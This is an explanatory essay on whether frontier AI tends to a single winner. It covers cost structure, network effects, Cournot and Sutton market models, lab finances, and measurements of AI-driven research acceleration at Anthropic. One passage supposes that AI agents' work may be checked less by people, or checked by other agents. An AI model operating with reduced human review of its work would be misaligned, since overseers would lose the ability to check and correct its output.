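# Is frontier AI a winner-take-all market, and does that make its firms compete ruthlessly?

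## What a winner-take-all market is, and how AI labs make money

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks for their users. An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains such models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. This work takes a lot of compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the documents for the company's planned share sale.

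People commit such sums only in the hope of a very large profit, and many people believe that most of the profit will go to one lab, or to two or three. If they are right, second place may be worth little, and the labs have reason to go to great lengths to avoid it. Whether they are right depends on costs, customers' habits and how easily a rival can catch up. Economists have studied all three for more than a century, in industries from railways to recorded music.

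### Four kinds of market

A winner-take-all market is one in which a small lead over rivals brings one firm nearly all the sales or profit. The idea was first used to explain individuals' earnings. Sherwin Rosen, in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), asked why a slightly better performer earns so much more than the next best. Part of the answer is that recording and broadcasting let one singer reach millions of listeners at little extra cost, and few listeners will settle for second best when the best costs about the same. Robert Frank and Philip Cook, in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), found the same pattern spreading through law, finance and publishing. Frank later wrote that rewards in such markets depend more on relative than on absolute performance. For example, an AI model that solves nine problems in ten is worth a lot if its rivals solve five, but very little if a free model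 also solves nine.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water pipes are the usual example, since laying a second set under the same street would double the digging without serving anyone new. The term describes costs, so a market can have a single winner without being a natural monopoly.

In an oligopoly, such as aircraft manufacturing or mobile networks, a few firms share the market, and each is large enough to affect prices. In a commodity market, buyers see no difference between sellers' products and take the cheapest, so competition drives the price down towards the cost of supplying one more unit. Even two firms with identical products and spare capacity can undercut each other until neither makes a profit, a situation economists call Bertrand competition. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra thought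 the AI labs were close to this situation.

### Why size lowers costs

A firm's fixed cost is what it must spend before its first sale, and its marginal cost is what each additional sale adds. If the fixed cost is F, the marginal cost is c and the firm sells q units, the average cost per unit is F/q + c. This average falls as q rises, which economists call economies of scale.

Suppose a product costs $10 billion to develop and then $1 per unit to supply. A firm that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2. A rival with equally good technology that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of $11. At a price of $3, the large firm makes $10 billion and the small one loses $8 billion. This is also an example of a natural monopoly, because one firm could supply all 11 billion units for $21 billion, while the two firms together spend $31 billion.

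How much this matters depends on the size of the market. If sales grew to 100 billion units and development still cost $10 billion, two firms with half the market each would have an average cost of $1.20 per unit, against $1.10 for a single supplier. A slightly better product could easily make up for the ten-cent difference. But if the cost of development also rose tenfold, to $100 billion, the average costs would be $3 and $2, and the second firm would again struggle to compete. Korinek and Vipra argued that the rising cost of a frontier model reduces the number of labs that a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. They could not tell whether development costs or the market would grow faster.

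As well as economies of scale, AI labs benefit from economies of scope, which are the savings a firm makes by using one asset for several products. These savings are large in AI because the same model can plan a holiday, check computer code and summarise a contract.

On these grounds, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, Vipra and Korinek counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. The published version of their work, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), still describes a possible tendency towards natural monopoly in the future. The cost argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish when a monopoly would form, and for at least that year it was a poor predictor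 of the number of competitors.

### Where a lab sits in the industry, and what it spends

The AI industry has several layers, each of which buys from the one below. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia dominates chip design, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that gave it 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Cloud companies buy the chips, put them in data centres and rent out the computing power. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. AI labs rent computing power, or build their own, to train and run models. Application makers then build products on those models, such as a program that drafts legal documents by sending requests to a lab's model. Part of what a law firm pays for that program passes down through every layer, and how much each layer keeps depends on the competition it faces. A lab could therefore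 win the market for models and still pay much of the gain to its chip supplier.

A single company can work in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its own search engine and office software. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports that researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found large US technology firms in all five layers they studied. They count five because they treat data tools as a separate layer.

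Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* divides AI labs' income into five streams: consumer apps, access to models for other companies' software, services for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect income through cloud computing and advertising.

AI labs spend their money mainly on research, training and inference. Training begins with a long and expensive run that produces a general model, which the lab then adapts to particular uses with further, cheaper training. The run that produces a released model is only part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list what comes before it: experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial data, and models that the lab never releases. Inference means running the finished model to serve users, and its cost rises with use.

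Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, roughly estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs and revenue from press reports of the company's own projections. Total costs were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion or so covered staff and everything else. Revenue was $4.5 billion.

So inference used up 60 cents of every dollar earned. An extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, and this difference weakens the common comparison between AI labs and software monopolies. The remaining $7 billion of Anthropic's costs did not depend much on sales. At a margin of 40 cents per dollar, the company would have needed $17.5 billion in revenue to cover them, nearly four times what it had.

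A year later, both sales and costs were far higher. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against $2.3 billion a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That expense fell from about 200 percent of revenue to 55 percent, which is roughly what economies of scale should produce, but Anthropic still recorded an operating loss of $693 million. A lab's research costs are fixed only in the sense that they do not vary with sales. They recur with every new model and keep rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A lab that stopped spending would save money for some months, but its model would then be outdated.

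### How customers can make a leader stronger

Low costs are a supply-side advantage. The best-known demand-side advantage is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the standard account. The effect is direct for telephones, because each new subscriber is someone else to call, and indirect for personal computers, because a popular machine attracts more software.

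In their model, all firms have the same costs, and customers choose a product according to how many others they expect to use it. In a small example based on their equations, the most eager customer would pay $10 for a product that nobody else used, and each unit sold by either firm lowers the price that buyers will pay by $1. Everyone expects firm A to have a large network, which adds $12 to the value of its product, and firm B to have none. Firm A does best by selling 11 units at $11 each. Firm B then finds no buyers even at a price of zero, so the expectation comes true. If everyone had expected two networks of equal size, the same two firms could have split the market evenly. Firms therefore benefit from being expected to win, which gives them a motive to look like the likely winner.

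Katz and Shapiro also asked when firms make their products compatible, so that all users count as one network. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it.

Alfred Marshall guessed in 1890 that when nobody could tell in advance which firm would lead a market, it would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", a remark that W. Brian Arthur quotes in *Increasing Returns* as the beginning of the subject. Arthur treated the growth of such a market as a sequence of partly random events. Each early customer who happens to choose one technology makes it a little more attractive to the next. Past some point the advantage reinforces itself and the market moves to one firm, which economists call tipping. The result can be lock-in, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In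 by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that the winning technology need not be the most efficient one. The economist Stephen Margolis disputes how these ideas have been applied, and a critique he co-wrote found the concept of network externality "improperly modeled, incorrectly supported and inappropriately applied" in important respects.

The direct network effect is weak for AI. As Korinek and Vipra point out, one person who uses ChatGPT gains little when another signs up. They give more weight to the data feedback loop, in which use produces data that improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. Labs do train on conversations with users, but this data is not the main source of improvement in the models. The loop also favours the leader only if extra data stays useful. If the value of extra data falls quickly, a lagging firm learns more from its next million conversations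 than the leader does. Korinek and Vipra take this result from the economist Joshua Gans.

They also describe a feedback loop that older industries lacked. Labs use their own models to write code and do research, so the lab with the best model may build the next one faster. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work.

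Another factor is switching costs, the money, time or trouble a customer loses by changing supplier. A company that has built its software around one model may have to rewrite and retest it for another. Even when switching is little trouble, habit keeps people with their current supplier. Switching costs protect firms that already have customers and give firms a reason to sell cheaply at first and raise prices later.

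### What keeps a market shared

Customers can also use several competing suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing. A business that pays for each request can send hard questions to one lab's model and easy ones to a cheaper rival, and change the mix from week to week. This is harder for consumers, because a flat monthly fee makes a second subscription look wasteful. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) raises this worry about labs with heavy fixed obligations, which must pay their bills even though customers can leave at any time.

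Differences between products also let several labs keep customers, as long as buyers' tastes differ and no model is best at everything. One buyer wants the model that programs best, and another wants the lowest price. A third wants an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so that it can run the model on its own computers and keep confidential files in-house. Such differences also protect the labs from the commodity outcome, because a buyer with a reason to prefer one model will pay extra for it.

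Economists also distinguish competition in a market from competition for it. Supermarkets compete in a market, for shoppers who visit several of them. Companies bidding for a city's only bus franchise compete for a market, since only the winner will run the buses. Competition for a market may be fierce even though it leaves the market with only one seller. Vipra and Korinek suggested that AI labs might compete for the entire economy, given how many kinds of work their models could do.

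### The claim in three parts

The claim that frontier AI is a winner-take-all business, with all that is supposed to follow, is really three claims.

One claim, about the market itself, is that a single lab will end up with nearly all the sales or profit. For this to hold, the advantages of size must grow faster than the market, and customers must mostly stay with one supplier. The winner must also keep its lead long enough to earn back what it spent.

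Another claim, about conduct, is that the prospect of a single winner makes firms compete ruthlessly because of the prize gap, the difference between what the winner of a contest gets and what a loser gets. In an essay for The American Prospect, Frank described two kinds of waste in such contests. Too many people enter, because each ignores how entering lowers the others' chances. Those who enter also spend ruinously to get ahead, much as athletes take steroids, which damage their health and give them no advantage once everyone takes them. In AI, Vipra and Korinek feared a version of this in which labs competing for the market release unsafe models too quickly.

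The last is that governments get involved in the contest. Governments have long regulated the prices and service of natural monopolies such as electricity suppliers, and Vipra and Korinek proposed similar rules for the makers of the most advanced models. A government may also want to choose the winner, or make sure the winner is not foreign.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Labs' conduct depends on what they expect, so they may behave ruthlessly to win a monopoly that no lab ever gets. Governments have reasons to take an interest in powerful AI no matter how many firms sell it.

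## The view that one firm will pull away from the rest

One firm can win the market only if its lead lasts. Frontier models have so far been easy to catch up with. Rivals soon overtook GPT-4, for example. People who still expect one lab to pull away argue that AI models, unlike cars or search engines, can do some of the work of making their successors, so the lab with the best model may also do research the fastest.

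### From tipping to self-improvement

Korinek and Vipra start from the digital platforms of the early 2000s. One firm opened a market, many others followed, and they lost money for years. When the losses became too large to bear, most firms disappeared, and the one or few that remained could charge monopoly prices. The losses were a reasonable gamble because each firm hoped to be the survivor. These markets tipped toward one or a few firms because of economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia. AI labs have similar cost advantages and similarly inert users, though they gain less from network effects and user data.

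Korinek and Vipra add to these the help that models give with research, which platforms never had. They call this the intelligence feedback loop. Each better model speeds up work on the next, while rivals with weaker models improve more slowly and fall further behind. Further progress may get harder as models improve, however, and the leader pulls away only if the difficulty doesn't rise too fast.

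The idea behind the extreme case dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project would come out of such an explosion far ahead of all the others. His answer depended on how long the explosion lasts compared with the gap between projects. If it takes days and the second project is six months behind, the leader finishes before its rival has begun. If it takes decades, a six-month lead hardly matters, and several projects go through the explosion at the same time. Bostrom was concerned with who might dominate the world, but Korinek and Vipra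 apply similar reasoning to a market and expect the explosion to end in a large monopoly.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Some people who run AI labs hold this view. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch in which Anthropic, then a small company, sought billions of dollars to build a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction refers to companies, in the plural, and would come true if three labs stayed level with each other and nobody else ever joined them. It therefore supports a closed group of leaders at least as well as a single winner.

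Three years later, in June 2026, Anthropic described the mechanism in more detail in *When AI builds itself*. It traced a path from chatbots that wrote snippets of code to agents that work for hours and pass tasks to other agents. The last step is "closing the loop", when Claude builds and trains its own successors. Anthropic added that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was "not inevitable".

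By October the loop was part of the case for buying Anthropic's shares. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, closing the loop is the core of the company's business plan. He also reads it as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this, which is the winner-take-all view of AI research.

The prospectus also has a passage on the pace of research, which Anthropic rewrote twice in about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research speed, which the company meets when it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the gain. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and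 on its overall rate of progress. It has not published enough of the underlying forecasts for outsiders to check them.

These statements probably include some salesmanship, since a lab that people expect to win can more easily attract capital, staff and customers. *When AI builds itself* appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy. But a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so the 2026 statements are somewhat better evidence of what Anthropic believes than the 2023 pitch was. OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, is acting on the same belief. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes both companies as racing to automate AI research.

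### When a lead grows

That two labs are running the same race matters a great deal to the argument, as a little mathematics makes clear. Let C be the capability of a lab's best model, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends only on C:

dC/dt = s(C)

In symbols, Korinek and Vipra's condition is that s increases with C, which happens if stronger models help research more than rising difficulty hinders it. The leader then improves faster than the follower, and the gap in capability widens. If rising difficulty has the larger effect, s decreases with C and the gap narrows.

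If both labs have the same function s, however, the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from each level to the next. It therefore reaches every level the same number of months after the leader, no matter how strong the feedback is. The loop can widen the gap in capability while this lag stays the same.

The table gives two invented cases with a lag of four months. In one, a lab's research speeds up from one point a month to two when the lab reaches level 100, and then stays at that speed. In the other, capability doubles every year.

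| Case | Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles once | 0 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Speed doubles once | 4 | 108 | 100 | 8 |
| Speed doubles once | 12 | 124 | 116 | 8 |
| Capability doubles yearly | 0 | 100 | 79 | 21 |
| Capability doubles yearly | 12 | 200 | 159 | 41 |
| Capability doubles yearly | 24 | 400 | 317 | 83 |

If the leading firm's research speeds up once, its lead grows only until the follower makes the same jump. The lead keeps growing only if research keeps getting faster. In *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, Zinner (2026) asks which of these is happening at Anthropic. The company's technical reports had suggested that an exceptional model, Mythos Preview, produced a one-time jump in progress, whereas a feedback loop would add speed with each new generation.

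How much a constant four-month lag hurts the second lab depends on how much AI improves in four months. If the leader's assistant is only slightly better, the leader wins a few contracts, and a patient customer could wait and buy the same capability from the second lab. But if the leader can sell a system that replaces a whole department while its rival still sells an assistant, the leader may win most of the customers before the rival has anything comparable, and keep many of them through inertia.

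The believers' best reason to expect research to keep speeding up is also arithmetic. Suppose that AI does a share a of research work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. A project that once took a year now takes 1 − a years, so research goes 1/(1 − a) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90 percent makes research ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. The last few tasks left to people matter most, which explains why the labs care so much about automating research completely. A lab at 99 percent would work ten times as fast as a rival at 90 percent, even if that rival were only months behind.

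No lab would get the full hundredfold gain, because even one that had automated all its researchers would still have to wait for its chips to run experiments. Its speed would then depend largely on how much compute it could afford.

### What lengthens the lag and what shortens it

For the lag itself to grow, the leader must have something that the follower will not also have a few months later. That could be money, since a better model earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which trains a better model. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this flywheel. But by Todd's figures, revenue grew faster at the company that was behind, at least in the years covered. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year, while OpenAI's, which was far larger at the start, grew three- to fourfold.

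Followers can also spend more than they earn, because investors will pay for compute in the hope of future profits. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. The leader's reinvested profit would become a real barrier to followers only if investors stopped funding them.

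Talent can also favour the leader. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers want to work where the compute is, and that they get more done alongside other good researchers. An entrant therefore has to pay a premium to hire them away. But the people it hires know what worked at their last employer, so each hire helps the entrant catch up.

Secrecy is probably the more important advantage. Labs shared their findings about model design quite freely before ChatGPT, and Korinek and Vipra blame competition for ending this practice. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it has knowledge that its rivals lack and could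 use.

A lab can also keep its best model to itself. Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public in the spring of 2026, on the grounds that it was too good at finding flaws in software. While a lab holds back such a model, its own researchers can use a tool that no rival can buy. The lab loses this advantage if it sells the model, because engineers at other labs can then program with it too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains in research skills among public models, which any lab can buy. Korinek and Vipra would make sure that outsiders get quick access to the leading labs' most capable tools. They also suggest requiring labs to disclose how they design their models, subject to safety concerns.

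Repeating a result costs less than discovering it, and rivals can learn from a released model as well as use it. They can study what it does, train their own models on its answers, and skip approaches its makers have visibly abandoned.

The record up to 2024 suggests that these equalising forces were strong. xAI had a model in the top three of a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. Anthropic and Google each held first place in that ranking for a time in 2024, and OpenAI took it back from Google within about a week. But this was before AI did much of the labs' research, so it can't settle whether the feedback loop will let one firm pull away.

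### How much of the research AI does now

The most quoted measure is the share of code that AI writes. Stokel-Walker reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing over 80 percent of the company's new code, compared with only a few percent until early 2025. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. By September, according to Infobae's account of the prospectus, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

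Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, modeled what the eightfold figure implies for the speed of research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One point from the discussion is that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and thought in fixed proportions, then even instant code could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. If code output rose eightfold, Anthropic must now be using more code per project, including to test ideas that nobody would have tested when code took longer to write. These extra tests have some value, but probably less on average than the ones researchers chose when they had to be selective.

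Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be too high if they overrate work done by similar models.

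If we accept the figure and assume that this work once took 26 percent of the researchers' time, the formula above gives a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people still lead, or smaller, if checking takes up the time saved. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents there worked six times as many hours as employees, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

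The best outside evidence on overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, and it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

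The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR said the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other labs tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how close these judgements are. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report, and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

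METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This seems to conflict with the shortage of human attention that Wilmers and colleagues describe, unless Anthropic checks its agents' work less or has other agents check it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

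That extrapolation assumes AI will soon be able to do the part of research that people still do. One could test this by asking a model to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently found. The model must never have seen the human method, or it might only repeat it.

A lab can speed up considerably before its models can pass such a test. AI can double a lab's speed by writing code, running experiments and sorting results while people still supply the ideas. Anthropic's assessment is that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, does not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers. By the arithmetic of automation, Anthropic is still at the stage where each further step brings a moderate gain.

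### The 2023 forecast and what would confirm it

The years that Anthropic named in its pitch are almost over, and no lab is too far ahead to catch. In November 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of test results. Anthropic was right that it would be among the leaders. Its stronger claim, that nobody else could catch up "in subsequent cycles", is about models from 2027 onward, and newcomers have yet to test it.

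Anthropic's experience in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea of a single winner. METR's estimates imply that the company's research was moving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Yet according to Mowshowitz, the practical quality of its models slipped relative to its rivals' in the third quarter. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had sped up too. METR studied only one lab from the inside, so its figures cannot show whether Anthropic gained on anyone. The effect may also be too recent to have reached released products, or progress on well-specified tests may be only loosely related to what customers want.

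The clearest sign of a compounding lead would be rivals taking longer to match each new best model. If they took four months, then six, then nine over three generations, with the same lab in front each time, that lab would be pulling away. A growing gap in test scores would be much weaker evidence, because faster progress widens the gap even if rivals stay four months behind. The labs compared would also need similar amounts of compute, because a rich lab could draw ahead through spending alone.

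Release dates might not show the change for some time. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use has a longer lead than its products suggest, and test scores reflect research that finished months earlier. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that in the past it recognised an acceleration in its own development only afterwards, even though it had all the data. Outsiders would need comparable figures from inside several labs. Anthropic has proposed three sets of measurements for this purpose, covering AI's share in research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute between uses. If OpenAI and Google published the same figures, outsiders could check whether the lab that hands the most research to AI also improves fastest.

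## The view that a few firms will share the market

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to do more and more of the work of building AI, but he doesn't expect one lab to take the whole market. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he predicted that three or perhaps four firms would supply frontier models and make solid but not enormous profits.

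### Amodei's forecast

Amodei says markets become concentrated either through network effects, which produce monopolies such as Facebook, or through high costs of entry, which produce small groups of suppliers, as in cloud computing. He thinks AI is like cloud computing. That seems right, because network effects are weak for AI models.

A newcomer needs both money and skill. An investor who gives it $100 billion is betting that it can do everything the established labs have learned to do. Even if it succeeds, its entry lowers everyone's profit margins, including its own. The investor therefore has to consider the profits available after the newcomer enters, which may be unattractive even while the existing labs do well.

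Amodei also thinks models differ more than cloud services do. He says Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, including different kinds of coding. In September 2024 Korinek and Vipra had called the leading models close substitutes. On a site where users compare two answers to the same request, OpenAI's best model had only about a 52 percent chance of beating Google's. But two models can be nearly even on average and still differ greatly on particular tasks. If half the requests were for coding and half for writing, a model that won all the coding comparisons and none of the writing ones would win half the time, and a programmer would still pay extra for it.

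The head of a lab has reason to predict an oligopoly, because a forecast of monopoly would interest antitrust regulators. Amodei joked that his lawyers never want him to use the word "monopoly". But his argument rests on numbers, some of which can be compared with Anthropic's accounts.

He imagines a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for training and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes $50 billion. More generally, let K be the compute bill, t the share of it that goes to training, and m the gross margin, meaning the share of revenue left after paying for inference. If we ignore staff and other costs,

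profit = K(m − t)/(1 − m)

The lab makes money when m is larger than t. In Amodei's example, m is two thirds and t is one half.

By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's gross profit in 2025 did not cover its spending on compute for research and training. Research and training took about 60 percent of its compute spending and its gross margin was 40 percent, so it lost about $2.3 billion on compute alone. Amodei explains that training budgets are still growing very fast. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and it earns $4 billion. The model makes $2 billion in profit, but the lab loses money because it is already spending $10 billion to train the next one. He expects profits once these budgets level off.

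Patel asked why a lab would ever let its training budget level off. Amodei answered that returns diminish. He said that raising training's share of compute from 50 to 70 percent would give the lab 1.4 times as much training but only a slightly better model, and that the extra $20 billion might do more good elsewhere. Patel raised a similar challenge about total compute. Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much by buying $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion, and Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

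The main disagreement is over how many more customers a slightly better model wins. If it wins slightly more, Amodei is right to save the $20 billion, but if it wins nearly all of them, the lab should spend the money, and so should its rivals, until the profits are gone. His calculation can't show that firms will share the market, because he assumes in it that a small lead brings only a small reward.

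### How many firms a market can carry

Amodei called the outcome he expects a Cournot equilibrium, after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published the theory in 1838. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price settles at the level that sells the total output. As long as compute is scarce, this model fits AI labs better than Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices. A lab whose chips are all busy has little reason to undercut its rivals, because it couldn't serve the customers it won. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first choose their capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's result.

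Suppose that the price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total that all firms sell. Each unit costs c to supply. A firm that sells one more unit earns P − c on it, but it also lowers the price of everything else it sells, which costs it b times its own sales q. It stops expanding when the two are equal:

P − c = bq

With n identical firms, Q = nq. Substituting this into the price equation gives each firm's sales and its profit before fixed costs:

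q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1))

profit = bq² = S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

S measures the size of the market. It doubles when the number of customers doubles, and it also rises when customers will pay more. Firms keep entering as long as this profit covers the fixed cost F. The number that fits is therefore

n = √(S/F) − 1

rounded down to a whole number.

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Firms that fit | Profit of each before fixed cost |
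|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 400 | 1 | 625 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 | 100 |

In the first row, four firms just cover their fixed costs. A fifth stays out because each firm would then earn about 69, less than the fixed cost of 100. If the fixed cost quadruples to 400 but the market stays the same size, two firms would earn only 278 each, so the market has room for just one. If the fixed cost and the market both quadruple, there is still room for four firms. If only the market quadruples, there is room for nine.

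People who expect one winner and people who expect a few can agree that frontier models are extremely expensive, but they disagree about whether the fixed cost of developing them will grow faster than the market.

The formula also assumes that the firms act independently, which is only partly true of AI labs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Google gains when Anthropic does well, so it has less reason to ruin Anthropic in a price war than the formula assumes. But Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own need for compute first, so it is arranging its own data centres, on leases that will cost $125.2 billion over five years.

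### When firms choose their own fixed costs

The formula takes F as given. F is nearly fixed for some products, such as salt, where a seller needs a plant of a certain size and not much else. But the cost of developing a frontier model isn't set in advance, because a lab spends whatever it thinks it needs to match its rivals.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of twenty food and drink industries in six countries, the economist John Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk costs, which are costs a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. When technology sets these costs, a larger market has room for more firms. Sutton called the other kind endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose themselves, as they do with advertising for soft drinks or breakfast cereals. A larger market raises the return on advertising, so firms advertise more and a newcomer has to do the same. Because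 this spending grows with the market, the number of large firms can stay small however big the market becomes.

In one version of Sutton's model, buyers spend a fixed total and look for the most quality per dollar. Each 1 percent improvement in quality requires a firm to raise its fixed spending by β percent. Firms enter until they only break even, which happens when

n + 1/n − 2 = β/2

In this equation, the number of firms a market can support doesn't depend on the market's size. Whether the market is worth $10 billion or $10 trillion, it can support four firms if β is 4.5, three if β is about 2.7, and only two if β is 1.

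The number of firms in this model depends on how expensive it is to improve quality. When it is expensive (a high β), no firm gains much by outspending the others, and several can survive. Amodei's diminishing returns fit this case, since each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. If AI that improves itself made large gains cheap, β would fall, and the market would move towards a monopoly. However, β refers to quality as customers value it, which might jump when an AI model becomes reliable enough to work alone, even if its test scores rise only a little.

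Sutton's argument fits the AI labs' spending well. It implies that they will put much of any revenue growth into better models, so a bigger market will not necessarily bring more competitors or higher profits. It also suggests why the number of leading firms might settle at three or four, as Amodei predicts, though nobody has measured β for AI.

### What the labs spend and what they earn

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute to train frontier systems roughly tripled every year for about 15 years. Google's Gemini Ultra used about $130 million of compute in 2023. If spending kept growing at that rate, a model would cost a trillion dollars by around 2030. Korinek and Vipra warn against taking this extrapolation too literally, because no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

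Amodei expects the trend to continue for some years. He told Patel that the industry would build about 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that this figure was roughly tripling each year and would reach perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the 2029 capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

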